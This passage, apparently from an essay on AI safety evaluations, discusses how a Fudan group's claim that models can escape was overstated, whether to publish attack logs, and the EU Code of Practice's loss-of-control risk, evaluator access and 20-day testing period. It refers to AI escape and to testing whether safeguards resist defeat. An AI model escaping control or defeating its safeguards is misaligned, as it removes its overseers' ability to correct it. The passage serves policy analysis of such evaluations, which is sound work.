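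All of this makes a test's results harder to exaggerate, though it doesn't make the test more realistic. If everyone who repeated the Fudan group's result had also stated its conditions, readers would have had little reason to take it as proof that models can escape. Publishing logs is harder for danger tests than for an iPhone app, because a record of a successful attack can help the next attacker. Evaluators can instead show the full logs to auditors and publish the methods, the number of attempts and the failures.

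The European Union has gone furthest in turning such advice into obligations. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that companies must assess. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and enough time. Where relevant, the information includes the system prompt, training data and earlier test results. For monitoring after release, companies must provide the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, along with its reasoning. Evaluators must also test whether safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

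The Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, but admit that others could interpret it differently. The Code's clearest figure is 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to rerun failed tests and adapt a harness to a new model, but half as long as Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial. Evaluators who wanted to measure laboratory uplift before a release would therefore have to start well before the Code's minimum period.
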